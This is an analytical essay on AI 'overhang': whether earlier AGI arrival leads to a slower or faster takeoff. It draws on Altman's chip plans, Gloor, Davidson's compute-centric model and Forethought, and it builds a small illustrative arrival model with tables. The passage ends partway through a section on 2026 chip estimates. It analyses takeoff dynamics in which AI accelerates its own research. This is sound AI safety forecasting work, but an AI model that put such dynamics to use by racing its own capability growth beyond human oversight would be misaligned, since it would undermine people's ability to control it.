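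### The $7 trillion objection

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Altman wanted to raise between $5 trillion and $7 trillion to expand chip production. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one-upmanship* (2024), Altman expected a shortage of AI chips and of factories to make them. Under the plan, OpenAI would work with investors, chipmakers and power suppliers to build new factories. Altman was already talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates. Seven trillion dollars was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023, according to a second Fortune article (2024).

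In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) contrasted this plan with the essay from the year before. As he read it, Altman's argument relied on compute still being scarce when AGI arrives, which would limit how quickly its successors could follow. More chips would weaken that limit. Lovely didn't expect Altman to raise the full amount, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

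Others agreed. Alexander wrote that people who had trusted OpenAI because of the overhang argument were feeling betrayed. *I'd also take $7 trillion*, a LessWrong post, adds that the argument was never a good one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Lovely's article, thought that the plan invalidated the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy. He said people wouldn't believe a company that tries to multiply investment in hardware while also saying that it must hurry because of an overhang.

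Altman retorted publicly that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks predicting failure, which does not address overhang. In the same forum discussion, one commenter suggested that special chips could keep OpenAI ahead of its rivals at pivotal moments, but another replied that the plan seemed to be to build many more factories around the world rather than make special chips for OpenAI. A third commenter suggested that Altman might think acceleration is good on balance while also wanting some safety work. That could well be true, and it would explain why he wanted the chips, but it would not make the plan consistent with his earlier argument.

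The objection is much stronger against OpenAI than against the claim about timelines. Lovely and Alexander both argue that a larger chip supply makes takeoff more dangerous, and Altman's argument assumed the same. If they are right, Altman was inconsistent, but his original reasoning could still be sound.

Two people defended the plan itself in the LessWrong discussion of Lovely's article. One of them, Logan Zoellner, argued that it made a slow takeoff more likely, because an AGI has less to exploit if people already have powerful AI and advanced chip factories when it arrives. He applied the same reasoning to an "advanced fab" overhang and a nanotechnology overhang, and concluded that advancing all technology improves safety.

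Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered with two thought experiments. If all the progress of the next century happened overnight, there would be extremely powerful AGI tomorrow after a one-day takeoff, so speeding everything up can't be the way to slow takeoff. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years and then resumed where they had left off, takeoff would be just as fast as it would have been without the pause. Delay alone therefore doesn't make takeoff faster. Acceleration helps only if it leaves in place whatever is holding AI back, so people who want a slow takeoff should speed up everything except that bottleneck. Byrnes said most people who expect AGI to come from current methods think the limited number of chips is at least a major part of the bottleneck, so more chips are the last thing they should want.

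This is probably the clearest statement of the view that earlier arrival means less overhang. It also shows that the ten-year-delay reply depends on chip factories continuing to work while AI researchers stop. Zoellner partly conceded, saying he had perhaps got carried away with the "everything overhang" idea. He still thought the $7 trillion plan was mostly aspirational, and that whatever came of it would have happened anyway.

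The other defender, who worked on hardware for running AI, compared the plan with a world in which investors ignore AI for twenty years. In that world, general-purpose computing becomes 256 times cheaper, so hardware worth $7 trillion costs about $27 billion, and somebody eventually trains a dangerous model on it. The chips in Altman's plan would instead go straight into AI clusters, and developers would learn about safety problems as they scaled up. The chips would also suit only certain kinds of network, so a superintelligence with a very different design probably couldn't use them.

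Byrnes replied that this was the wrong comparison, because OpenAI exists in either case and the choice is whether it also gets the chips. Specialised chips might limit the insight overhang if the insight requires a very different kind of network. But they do not limit the copies overhang for an AGI that resembles current models, since they are designed to run such models.

Altman did not get his $7 trillion in 2024, but in a later comment Lovely noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* lists Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle among the partners in that expansion. These deals count against the assumption that chip supply grows slowly and independently of AI, because progress in AI persuaded investors to pay for more chips.

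According to Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate it grows thirtyfold in less than three years, rather than the seven implied by Alexander's figures. Alexander was counting all the world's computers, and AI capacity can grow faster than the total because chip factories are switching to AI from other products. Newman expects this switching to become harder. He cites the conventional view that AI will take up most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030, after which capacity can't keep growing at the current rate, and he thinks a shortage of memory chips might slow growth sooner. Until then, hardware will limit an AGI's successors less than Alexander's argument requires, and the earlier an AGI arrives, the more likely it is that factories can still switch.

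## The case that earlier arrival means more overhang

When Altman published his essay, the compute used for AI had room to grow in other ways besides switching more chip factories to AI. Developers could spend far more on a training run than any of them had so far, and they could use a much larger share of the world's chips. The reader who questioned Altman's claim in *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, the LessWrong thread about the essay, therefore thought that the overhang was most obviously large if arrival was very early.

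The reader was thinking of overhang as scale-up headroom, but saw one way Altman could be right. If transformative AI needs one or a few game-changing insights, hardware accumulates until researchers find them. The reader asked whether this was Altman's view, which would be surprising because many people had seemed fairly confident that algorithms don't improve in such jumps.

### Before and after the ramp-up

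Three months later, Lukas Gloor (2023) made the argument more fully in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*. He wanted legal limits on the largest training runs, so he had to answer people who thought faster progress now would make takeoff slower later.

He separates the growth of training runs into two phases. During the "ramp-up", runs grow because developers spend more on each one and because each dollar buys more compute. The ramp-up ends when the leading developer reaches the most it will ever be willing to spend on a run. After that, runs grow mostly because hardware gets cheaper, with a small contribution from economic growth.

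Suppose the most anyone will pay for a training run is $100 billion, the largest run so far cost $100 million, and spending triples every year. The ramp-up then lasts a little over six years. If transformative AI arrives after two years, the run that produces it costs $900 million, and the developer could still pay for one about 110 times larger. If it arrives after five years, the factor is about 4, and after seven years or more it is 1. So under these assumptions, a longer timeline can reduce the headroom or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it. An increase would require a jump in the spending limit or in the supply of chips, like those in the 2023 reconstruction of OpenAI's case.

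The example also shows why hurrying doesn't help much during the ramp-up. If transformative AI takes a $900 million run, there is room for one about 110 times larger whether developers reach that scale in two years or in one. Gloor concludes that faster progress in this phase mainly shortens timelines and has at most a slight effect on takeoff. The argument for doing larger runs today works only if transformative AI needs so much compute that it arrives after the ramp-up.

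Gloor argued that this leaves opponents of limits with two options. One is to be confident that transformative AI is out of reach during the ramp-up, though he thought nobody could justify that confidence in 2023. The other is to accept a worse outcome if transformative AI comes early in exchange for a better one if it comes late. He was sceptical of this trade because slowing down too late can't be undone, while slowing down too early might still be fine.

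Gloor also considers a thought experiment close to Christiano's, in which developers spend billions of dollars to train GPT-3 many years before it came out. He grants that safety research might then have been much further along. But people looking back at GPT-3 can assume that the next increases in scale would stop short of transformative AI, and nobody in 2023 could assume that about the increases still to come. He also thinks GPT-3 was an unusually informative step for researchers.

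### Davidson's model of the distance to AGI

Gloor's argument gives little indication of how much faster takeoff would be with more headroom, but Davidson's 2023 model provides some numbers. Its three basic inputs come from Cotra's earlier forecasting work: the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, and the growth of the largest training run. The first is a wide range of guesses, including some probability that no amount of compute would be enough.

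AGI becomes possible when growing training runs reach the falling compute requirement. In Cotra's version, algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates. In Davidson's, their progress depends on research spending, which rises as AI becomes more valuable, and AI systems do part of the research before AGI exists.

To work out how much research those systems can do, he needs to know how far AI has come at each point on the way. For this he uses the "effective FLOP gap":

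effective FLOP gap = effective compute to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks / effective compute to train AI that can do 20% of them

This gap is between two levels of capability reached with the same methods, while the efficiency gap is between two sets of methods at the same level of capability. One gap could therefore be large while the other is small.

Davidson puts the effective FLOP gap at about 10,000, but thinks anything from 10 to 100 million is plausible. The evidence is weak and conflicting. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more steps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of human brain size suggest a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, and if that relationship held over a much wider range, a factor of 100 or less might be enough.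 Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic. It also ignores the likelihood that AI will be much better than people at some tasks long before it can do others.

The length of takeoff is then roughly the size of the gap, in orders of magnitude, divided by the number of orders of magnitude developers cross each year.

### Why an easier AGI means a faster takeoff

Davidson's median guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP. In that case, he gives a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 50% chance that it lasts less than three years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report's main lessons, he says the chances are 40% and 70% if the requirement is about 10^31 FLOP, which is 100,000 times lower.

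These are Davidson's personal judgements, based on adjusting his simulation results, and he warns that they could easily change. The simulations show the same pattern, however. With the lower requirement, the median date at which AI could automate all cognitive tasks moves from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortens from 2.9 years to 1.7.

One reason is that if AGI takes less compute to train, there is less room for a large gap between the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and the compute needed for AGI. In 2023 Davidson thought that AI trained with 10^27 effective FLOP, about 300 times more than the best systems of the time, still couldn't do 20% of these tasks. The gap could therefore be up to nine orders of magnitude if AGI takes 10^36 effective FLOP, but no more than four if it takes 10^31.

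The other reason is spare hardware. Davidson estimated in 2023 that developers could increase the largest training run's share of the world's computing by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He expected that factor to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030 as runs grew. If AGI is easy to develop, takeoff begins while the share is still small, and developers can make their runs much larger with existing chips. If AGI is hard to develop, the share may already be near its maximum when takeoff begins, and chips may also be close to the limits of current designs. Davidson says that using a larger fraction of the world's chips is central to takeoffs of less than a year.

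How much difference does the spare hardware make by itself? Davidson's simplest calculation leaves out any help that AI gives to research. Effective compute in the largest run then grows about fivefold a year while developers are raising their share of the world's chips, and about two and a half times a year once they can't raise it any further. These two rates give the following takeoff lengths:

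| Room to raise the share of chips | Gap of 10,000 | Gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 5 years |
| Tenfold | 7.5 years | 2.9 years |
| Hundredfold | 5.7 years | 2.9 years |

With a gap of 10,000 and no room, takeoff lasts 10 years. Hundredfold room cuts that to 5.7 years, and reducing the gap to 100 without adding room cuts it to 5. So in this simple version, more room and a smaller gap have about equally strong effects, and together they cut takeoff to less than a third of its original length. Beyond some point, more room doesn't shorten takeoff further, because takeoff ends before developers have used it. In Davidson's full simulations, AI's contribution to research shortens takeoff by a further factor of about 2.5.

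The link between easy AGI and fast takeoff also depends on which tasks one counts. The figures so far are for tasks in the whole economy, but Davidson also reports the time between AI that could automate 20% of the tasks in hardware and software research and AI that could automate all of them. On this measure, the lower requirement reduces the median only from 4.3 years to 3.7. It doesn't shorten the fastest tenth of simulated takeoffs, which last up to 1.7 years with the lower requirement and up to 1.6 with the higher one. The research tasks are arguably the better measure for people who worry mainly about AI speeding up its own development, and they give much less support to the idea that early arrival means fast takeoff.

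### Why a slower takeoff can bring AGI sooner

The link between easy AGI and fast takeoff seems to conflict with Davidson's other finding that slower takeoff goes with earlier AGI if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed.

If AGI needs 10^36 effective FLOP and the gap is 10,000, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks needs 10^32. If the gap is a million, that AI needs only 10^30, so developers have it much sooner and it can help with research for longer. Its help makes AGI arrive earlier, but takeoff is longer because it started so much earlier. When Davidson varied the gap in his model, each change that shortened takeoff by two years delayed AGI by three years.

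A more recent forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), shows how much this help can matter. It predicts that AI will take over all coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did, in significant part because it estimates that AI will speed up research less before that point.

The two findings are compatible because they involve different changes. A lower requirement for AGI makes takeoff end sooner and tends to narrow the gap, so takeoff is faster. A wider gap with the same requirement makes takeoff start earlier and proceed more slowly. Both changes shorten timelines, so someone who learns only that AGI will arrive in 2032 can't tell which has happened. Davidson's analysis ranks the requirement as the most important influence on takeoff speed and the gap as the second, so an early date should probably make people expect a fast takeoff, but not with much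 confidence.

A wide gap may also leave less spare hardware. In Davidson's model, investors and developers "wake up" to AI's potential when it could automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, then quickly raise the share of chips that goes into the largest run. The wider the gap, the more time they have to raise that share to its limit before AGI arrives. The result could be an early AGI, little headroom and a slow takeoff, the combination Altman hoped for. But the size of the gap depends on how hard some tasks are for AI compared with others, and a company can't widen it by working faster.

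### Slower takeoff on longer timelines

Forethought, a research organisation, also expects early AGI and fast takeoff to go together. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares futures in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It gives two reasons to expect slower takeoff in the later ones.

The first concerns the feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress, by improving software, designing better chips, or expanding chip production. Better software can be deployed quickly, whereas new factories take years to build. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster loops earlier. A takeoff that starts in 2027 would therefore probably rely mostly on software and increase capabilities rapidly, while a later one is more likely to depend on making more chips.

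This reason doesn't quite fit the note's own dates. Forethought defines each future by when AI can do all AI research, so even in the 2045 case the software loop is only fully automated in 2045. The argument therefore has to assume something that would make the loop slower in 2045 than in 2027, such as that researchers had already found most of the good algorithms, or that chip design and production had already been speeding up for years.

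The second reason is that if each improvement in AI is harder, more expensive or more time-consuming, AGI takes longer to reach and progress beyond it is also slower. This is a more general version of Davidson's point about difficulty. It doesn't depend on his gap or his estimates of chip supply, so it could hold even if he was wrong about both. But the note and Davidson's model are not independent evidence, since both rely heavily on the same assumption.

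Neither of Forethought's reasons is about unused hardware. The loop argument comes closer, since a software-driven takeoff can happen on existing chips. But that takeoff would be fast because better algorithms remain to be found, which is the efficiency gap. The difficulty argument would apply even if developers had been using every chip in the world for years.

### How much of this is about overhang

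Even if Davidson and Forethought are right about takeoff speed, earlier arrival may not mean more overhang. The larger share of chips in Davidson's model is a case of unused hardware, and it supports the reader who objected in 2023. The smaller gap would make takeoff faster even if no chips were spare, so it is not a case of unused hardware.

Davidson's takeoff also ends at about the point where Altman's begins, and by then the spare chips may be gone. Davidson attributes the speed after AGI to software research instead. There would be enough AGIs to increase the effort going into that research more than tenfold, and he thinks algorithms might double in efficiency in a month or less.

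That depends on how many AGIs existing hardware can run, and an early arrival might mean fewer. Davidson notes that if AGI takes less than 10^28 FLOP to train, there may be too few copies to speed up research much, though he still expects superintelligence within a year. His best-guess training requirement implies about ten trillion copies. In the same model, an early AGI has more scale-up headroom but a smaller copies overhang, so whether the total overhang is larger depends on how much each matters.

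A separate mathematical model, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, assumes that explosive takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, so one kind of overhang can shrink only if another grows. For example, if AGI needs 10^30 effective FLOP, developers with 10^26 FLOP of hardware need algorithms 10,000 times better than the starting point, while developers with 10^27 FLOP need algorithms only 1,000 times better. If the best algorithms that anyone could soon find are a million times better than the starting point, the developers with 10^26 FLOP reach AGI with a factor of 100 left to discover, and those with 10^27 FLOP reach it with a factor of 1,000 left. The developers with more hardware have used up some headroom but left a larger efficiency gap.

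In this model, the room for better software is the largest overhang and the one that takeoff uses up fastest. The speed at which it does so depends partly on the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it, and this gap grows quickly with investment. Raising investment earlier makes takeoff significantly faster if investment would not otherwise have reached its maximum before takeoff, as with short timelines, but doesn't change takeoff's highest speed if it would have. This is worse for Altman's position than Gloor's argument, which implied only that extra investment during the ramp-up would make little difference.

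Altman's defenders can reply that a timeline developers shorten through effort is different from one that is short because AGI turned out to be easy. This is a good reply to Davidson's comparison of requirements and to Forethought's point about difficulty, since nobody chooses how hard AGI is. It doesn't answer Gloor or the backfire model, because both are about what happens when developers choose to invest more. But in both, that investment is mostly in larger training runs, not in the early search for better algorithms that Alexander had in mind.

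## The case that the answer depends on the definition and on the cause

The reader who first objected to Altman's claim later acknowledged, in *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, that the answer might depend on which kind of overhang he meant. They had assumed he used the term as they did, but were no longer sure.

### Before AGI and after it

The same facts can support both answers, depending on which kind of overhang is meant. A comment on *Taboo "compute overhang"* separates "pre-AGI" overhang, the chance of reaching AGI before training runs are as large as developers could quickly make them, from "post-AGI" overhang, the room that the first AGI has to improve its own algorithms. The original objection holds for the pre-AGI kind, but the commenter thought Altman's claim "quite straightforward" for the post-AGI kind.

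The objector also distinguishes ten years of work from ten years of waiting. This distinction is about why AGI comes late, so it applies even when the definition of overhang is fixed, and it matters at least as much as the choice of definition.

### A small model of arrival

In Cotra's and Davidson's models, AGI arrives when the largest training run reaches the amount of compute AGI requires. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI milestones, traces this approach to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the speed of the human brain to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010.

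A much simpler version is enough to test the claims about overhang. All of its inputs are illustrative:

largest run after t years = 10^26 × 4^t FLOP

requirement after t years = starting requirement / 3^t

AGI arrives when the two are equal, which means:

12^t = starting requirement / 10^26

The starting requirement is the compute that training AGI would take with today's methods. The fourfold yearly increase in the largest training run is close to the combined growth of investment and compute per dollar given earlier. The threefold improvement in methods is a mid-range guess. The model leaves out AI's help with research, which would make both dates below earlier.

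Suppose AGI would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. Developers are short by a factor of 100, and they close the distance by a factor of 12 a year, so AGI arrives after 1.9 years in a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If AGI would take 10^32 FLOP, they are short by a factor of a million. AGI then arrives after 5.6 years in a run of 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP. These two cases, an "easy world" and a "hard world", give very different overhangs:

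| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement with today's methods | 10^28 FLOP | 10^32 FLOP |
| Arrival | 1.9 years | 5.6 years |
| Compute used to train the first AGI | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Copies on the training cluster | 460,000 | 6 million |
| Scale-up headroom | 42 | 7 |
| Efficiency gap, if the best methods need 10^24 FLOP in both worlds | 1,300 | 220,000 |
| Efficiency gap, if the best methods need a millionth of the starting requirement | 130,000 | 2,200 |

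### Copies and headroom

The first AGI in the hard world uses 170 times as much training compute as the one in the easy world, so by the square-root rule its training cluster can run about 13 times as many copies. The counts in the table assume, as before, that training lasts 100 days and each copy produces 50 tokens a second.

This mismatch between the hardware needed to train a model and to run it was already large in 2023. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips and could run it on about 8, so the training hardware could run about 1,250 copies.

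The effect is weaker if we count all the hardware that developers could use, rather than the training cluster alone. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the hard world has 30 times as much hardware as the easy world when AGI arrives, but each copy needs 13 times as much, so the hard world can run only 2.3 times as many copies. If the stock less than doubled each year, the hard world would run fewer copies than the easy one, because in this model the hardware that each copy needs doubles for every year that AGI takes to arrive.

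Suppose developers could quickly arrange a run 100 times larger than the largest actual run today. If the largest attainable run grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest actual run grows fourfold, headroom, the ratio between them, shrinks by a factor of 1.6 a year. It falls to 42 by the time AGI arrives in the easy world and to 7 in the hard one.

In this model, headroom would fall to 1 after 9.8 years, when Gloor's ramp-up ends. Both worlds get AGI before then, so both have a pre-AGI overhang by the commenter's definition, though the easy world has far more. If the attainable run grew faster than the actual one, later arrival would mean more headroom. This seems unlikely during a ramp-up, because for years developers have raised their spending faster than the world has added chips. A sudden jump in chip supply could still make the attainable run grow faster for a while.

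So if AGI arrives earlier, there will be fewer copies of it but more room to scale up the next one. Two people who agree on every number in the model could still disagree about Altman's claim if one measures overhang by the number of copies and the other by the room to scale up.

### Why the "straightforward" answer can reverse

The efficiency gap is closest to the post-AGI overhang. In the model, shorter timelines can go with a larger or a smaller gap, depending on the "floor", which is the compute that AGI would need with the best methods people or AIs could soon find.

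With a floor of 10^24 FLOP in both worlds, the commenter is right. The easy world starts with methods 10,000 times worse than the best ones. By the time AGI arrives, researchers have improved them by a factor of 7.7, which leaves them 1,300 times worse. The hard world starts with methods 100 million times worse. Researchers there have more time and improve them by a factor of 450, but that still leaves them 220,000 times worse.

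But suppose the floor is always a millionth of the starting requirement, so 10^22 FLOP in the easy world and 10^26 in the hard one. Researchers in the hard world have three times as long before AGI arrives, so they find more of the possible millionfold improvement. The gap when AGI arrives is 2,200 in the hard world and 130,000 in the easy one, so under this assumption shorter timelines mean a larger overhang.

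The two floors correspond to different reasons why AGI might be hard. If the floor is the same in both worlds, AGI itself is equally demanding, and people in the hard world have worse methods. If the floor is proportional, AGI is a harder problem in the hard world for every method, including the best. The commenter's claim is straightforward only if one assumes that AGI comes early because today's methods are already good.

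Between these cases, the efficiency gap is the same in both worlds if the floor is 170 times higher in the hard world, because the first AGI there also uses 170 times as much compute. If the floor is higher than that, the gap is larger in the easy world, and if it is lower, the gap is larger in the hard world. If half of the extra difficulty, measured in orders of magnitude, is due to the problem and half to poor methods, the floor is 100 times higher in the hard world and the gap there is only 1.7 times as large. That is close to no difference, given how uncertain the floor is.

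There is an argument for each kind of floor, but neither argument is conclusive. The human brain suggests a floor that doesn't move, because the brain is equally efficient however far today's methods are from it. But the longer researchers have failed to solve a problem, the harder its good solutions probably are to find soon, which suggests a floor that does move.

The commenter's corrected definition was about intelligence at a fixed amount of compute, rather than compute at a fixed level of intelligence. The claim still fails under this definition, because an AGI that finds methods 1,300 times more efficient can train a successor on the same hardware as if it had 1,300 times more compute, and a larger factor gives a smarter successor in either world.

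The effective FLOP gap of 10,000 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* lies between 1,300 and 220,000. If progress beyond AGI required about the same proportional increase in effective compute as equal progress within that gap, a factor of 1,300 would produce somewhat less progress than crossing the whole gap, and a factor of 220,000 would produce more.

### Working and waiting

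The easy and hard worlds differ in how difficult AGI is. The ten-year argument depends on comparing two worlds where AGI is equally difficult, but people delay it in one of them.

Suppose AI researchers in the easy world stop for 3.7 years while chipmakers carry on. AGI then arrives after 5.6 years, as in the hard world, but developers still need only 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train it. The attainable run has meanwhile grown 30-fold, so headroom at arrival is about 1,250, compared with 7 in the hard world, where researchers kept working through those years.

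The objector and the person who answered them can therefore both be right. Later arrival means less headroom if people need the extra years to build AGI, but much more if they spend those years waiting. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes the second case when it warns about a moratorium on large training runs.

Waiting has less effect on the other quantities. The training cluster is the same size as it would have been without the delay, so it can run the same number of copies, although the world's whole stock of hardware can run 30 times as many. If research really did stop, the efficiency gap doesn't change either. (A real pause might let research on methods continue, or discourage chipmakers from building, and then the results would be different.)

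### Two ways to hurry

In the arrival model, a company can hurry AGI either by improving its methods faster or by increasing its training runs faster.

Take the hard world, and suppose developers raise one of the two growth rates by half. Methods could improve 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, or the largest run could grow sixfold a year instead of fourfold. Each change closes the distance to AGI by a factor of 18 a year, so in both cases AGI arrives after 4.8 years instead of 5.6. The overhangs are not at all alike, though:

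| | No hurry | Faster research | Faster spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.8 years |
| Compute used to train the first AGI | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 5.2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Copies on the training cluster | 6 million | 3.5 million | 9.2 million |
| Scale-up headroom | 7 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Efficiency gap, with a floor of 10^24 FLOP | 220,000 | 75,000 | 520,000 |

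Faster spending increases every overhang that faster research reduces, and vice versa. The backfire model has the same trade-off, and in both cases the cause is that AGI arrives at a fixed level of capability.

The uncertainty about the floor does not affect these comparisons, because any fixed floor applied to all three columns would give the same ratios between the gaps. So the commenter's "straightforward" claim is correct when research shortens the timeline, which is also the case Alexander had in mind, and wrong when higher spending on training runs shortens it.

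*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* estimates that the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year when developers use up the room for investment three times faster before takeoff. That is a small change, but it ignores the effect of larger training runs on the number of copies. With that effect included, the maximum speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year.

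The absolute numbers are absurdly high, and the post describes them as much more illustrative than predictive. The comparison is more interesting because it suggests that extra copies cause most of the harm. The result contradicted the author's initial belief that investing early might soften takeoff, and a rough check with Davidson's simulator showed the same trend as the author's model. The author still warned that the post might be wrong in important ways and may overestimate the effect of the extra copies.

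A commenter objected that the model treats the spending overhang as constant. The commenter said it doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on producing AI chips, so developers who spend quickly give it less time to grow. The small arrival model can include this growth. If developers in the hard world speed up research and spending in the same proportion, so that AGI again arrives after 4.8 years, the first AGI uses as much compute as it would have without the speedup. The number of copies and the efficiency gap also stay the same. But the attainable run has had less time to grow, so headroom falls from 7 to 3.6. This reduction is a real but fairly modest benefit of hurrying.

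Developers can also bring a capability forward in a way that reduces the number of copies they can run. The backfire post suggests making an existing model more capable with "scaffolding", software that has the model work through a task in many steps or in many parallel instances. In its example, developers accept a thousandfold higher running cost in 2029 and can run 10 AI researchers, instead of waiting until 2030 and running 10,000. The world would see what such systems can do while there were still very few of them. But the thousandfold higher cost is itself a kind of efficiency gap, because anyone who found out how to avoid it could run 10,000 researchers instead of 10.

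### Hurrying AGI and learning that it is near

"Shorter timelines mean less overhang" can be a causal claim, that making AGI arrive sooner would reduce the overhang, or an evidential one, that learning AGI will arrive soon is a reason to expect less overhang. The evidential claim can be true without the causal one, because worlds where AGI arrives soon may already differ from worlds where it arrives later. Similarly, a patient who goes home from hospital early is probably healthier than one who stays, but sending patients home early doesn't make them healthy.

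Altman's wording is causal, since he writes that shorter timelines "lead to" a slower takeoff. The 2023 reconstruction moves between the two readings. Its central premise is that slow takeoff is more likely *given* short timelines, which could be true simply because an early date is evidence about takeoff speed. But its advice that a leading company might use up the available overhang depends on the causal reading.

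One commenter on the reconstruction complained that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed is mostly a property of the technology, but that a company can choose whether to accelerate. The commenter then compared the results of that choice in two possible worlds. If takeoff is naturally fast and alignment is hard, humanity's chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and 0% if they accelerate. If overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, the chance is 5% if they hold back and 50% if they accelerate. If both worlds are equally likely, the average is 3% without acceleration and 25% with it.

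This is the right way to set out the decision, but nearly all of the advantage comes from the increase from 5% to 50%. That increase is based on the assumption that acceleration reduces whichever overhang is dangerous. In the arrival model, whether it does depends on how the company accelerates. If the danger is a large efficiency gap, a company that accelerates by buying more chips makes it worse.

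The evidential reading is still useful for people who can't affect the date much. Forethought's comparison of AGI in 2027, 2035 and 2045 uses this reading, because its purpose is to decide which scenarios deserve money and work. If takeoff is slower in the later scenarios, there may be a long period in which safety researchers can pay for work by human-level AIs that people can still control, and a donor might want to save some money for it. That decision doesn't depend on whether delaying AGI would make takeoff slower.

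Even as evidence about overhang, a new forecast date is ambiguous and can easily mislead readers who don't know why it moved. With its original settings, Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040. According to AI Futures Project, updating it with newer data brings the median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because both compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. This looks like the case in which research and spending speed up together, and it gives little reason to think that AGI is an easier problem. AI Futures Project's own forecast for the automation of coding moved later, more because of changes to its modelling than because of new evidence.

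### What an early arrival says about insight overhang

The insight overhang is a probability, so the two readings come apart most clearly here. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a sufficient insight is within reach. If it is, they expect AGI within two years with a probability of 30%, and otherwise with a probability of 3%. (These numbers are also just for illustration.) If AGI then arrives within two years, the probability that the insight had been within reach rises to 71%:

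0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03) = 0.71

A very early AGI is therefore evidence that the overhang existed. The main alternative explanation is that current methods, with obvious adjustments, were already enough to build AGI. The commenter counts that as a pre-AGI overhang too, so on this definition an early arrival nearly always means there was an overhang.

If two years pass without AGI, the same calculation lowers the probability from 20% to 15%. But more hardware exists by then, so a less impressive insight would be enough. The insight overhang could rise or fall over time, depending on whether hardware grows faster than people lose confidence that an easy insight exists.

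The causal effect of finding a given insight sooner is clearer. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* imagines that researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, only in 2032. With the hardware of the 2030s already available, the world might have gone from the first transformer to GPT-8 by 2035. Researchers actually published the transformer in 2017, when developers had far fewer chips and had to build up to large models over several years.

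In the arrival model, suppose an insight cuts the compute required for AGI to 10^27 FLOP as soon as somebody finds it. If somebody finds it after two years, developers could quickly arrange a run 62 times larger than AGI needs. If somebody finds it after eight years, they could arrange a run about 15,000 times larger than AGI needs, and the total stock of hardware could run 244 times as many copies of the AGI as it could after two years. Altman's claim therefore holds when an insight like this is the cause, because finding it earlier is much better.

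In this case, the headroom that matters for takeoff is how far developers can scale up the new method once they have the insight. The usual formula instead compares the attainable run with the largest actual one, which used the old methods. Actual runs keep growing while people wait for the insight, so headroom by that formula falls from 39 to 2.3.

### How the sign depends on the cause

The table below shows how earlier arrival affects each overhang, for each reason AGI might come earlier. The "no pause" column compares steady work with a pause in which AI research stops but chip production continues. "Undetermined" means that the cause alone doesn't determine the sign of the effect. For example, an easier problem doesn't determine how good the best methods are, and an insight that comes early may leave many others to find or very few. More research makes an insight easier to find but also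 leaves fewer of them, so it could raise or lower insight overhang.

Altman's claim is strongest in the row for copies on all available hardware, the meaning closest to Bostrom's. Earlier arrival reduces that overhang regardless of the cause, provided that the stock of chips more than doubles each year and that the hurry doesn't lead people to build many more chips. Altman's company can't easily rely on the last condition, because it is trying to get many more chips built.

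| Meaning | Easier problem | More effort | No pause | Earlier insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies on the training cluster | Less | Research: less. Spending: more | Same | Undetermined |
| Copies on all available hardware | Less, if the stock more than doubles yearly | Research: less, on the same condition. Spending: less | Less | Less |
| Scale-up headroom | More, during the ramp-up | Research: more. Spending: less | Less | Less, counted from the run that AGI needs |
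| Efficiency gap | Undetermined | Research: less. Spending: more | Same | Undetermined |
| Insight overhang | Probably more | Undetermined | Less | Undetermined |

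## How much spare hardware there is in 2026

In the arrival model, scale-up headroom shrinks because the largest training run grows fourfold a year, while the largest run that developers could quickly arrange grows only 2.5-fold. Both rates were assumptions, but the information available by late 2026 about chips and training runs is enough to check them roughly, although most of it comes from outsiders' estimates.

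### The world's AI chips and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), this means comparing a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that suits AI, with an H100's. One of Google's recent chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

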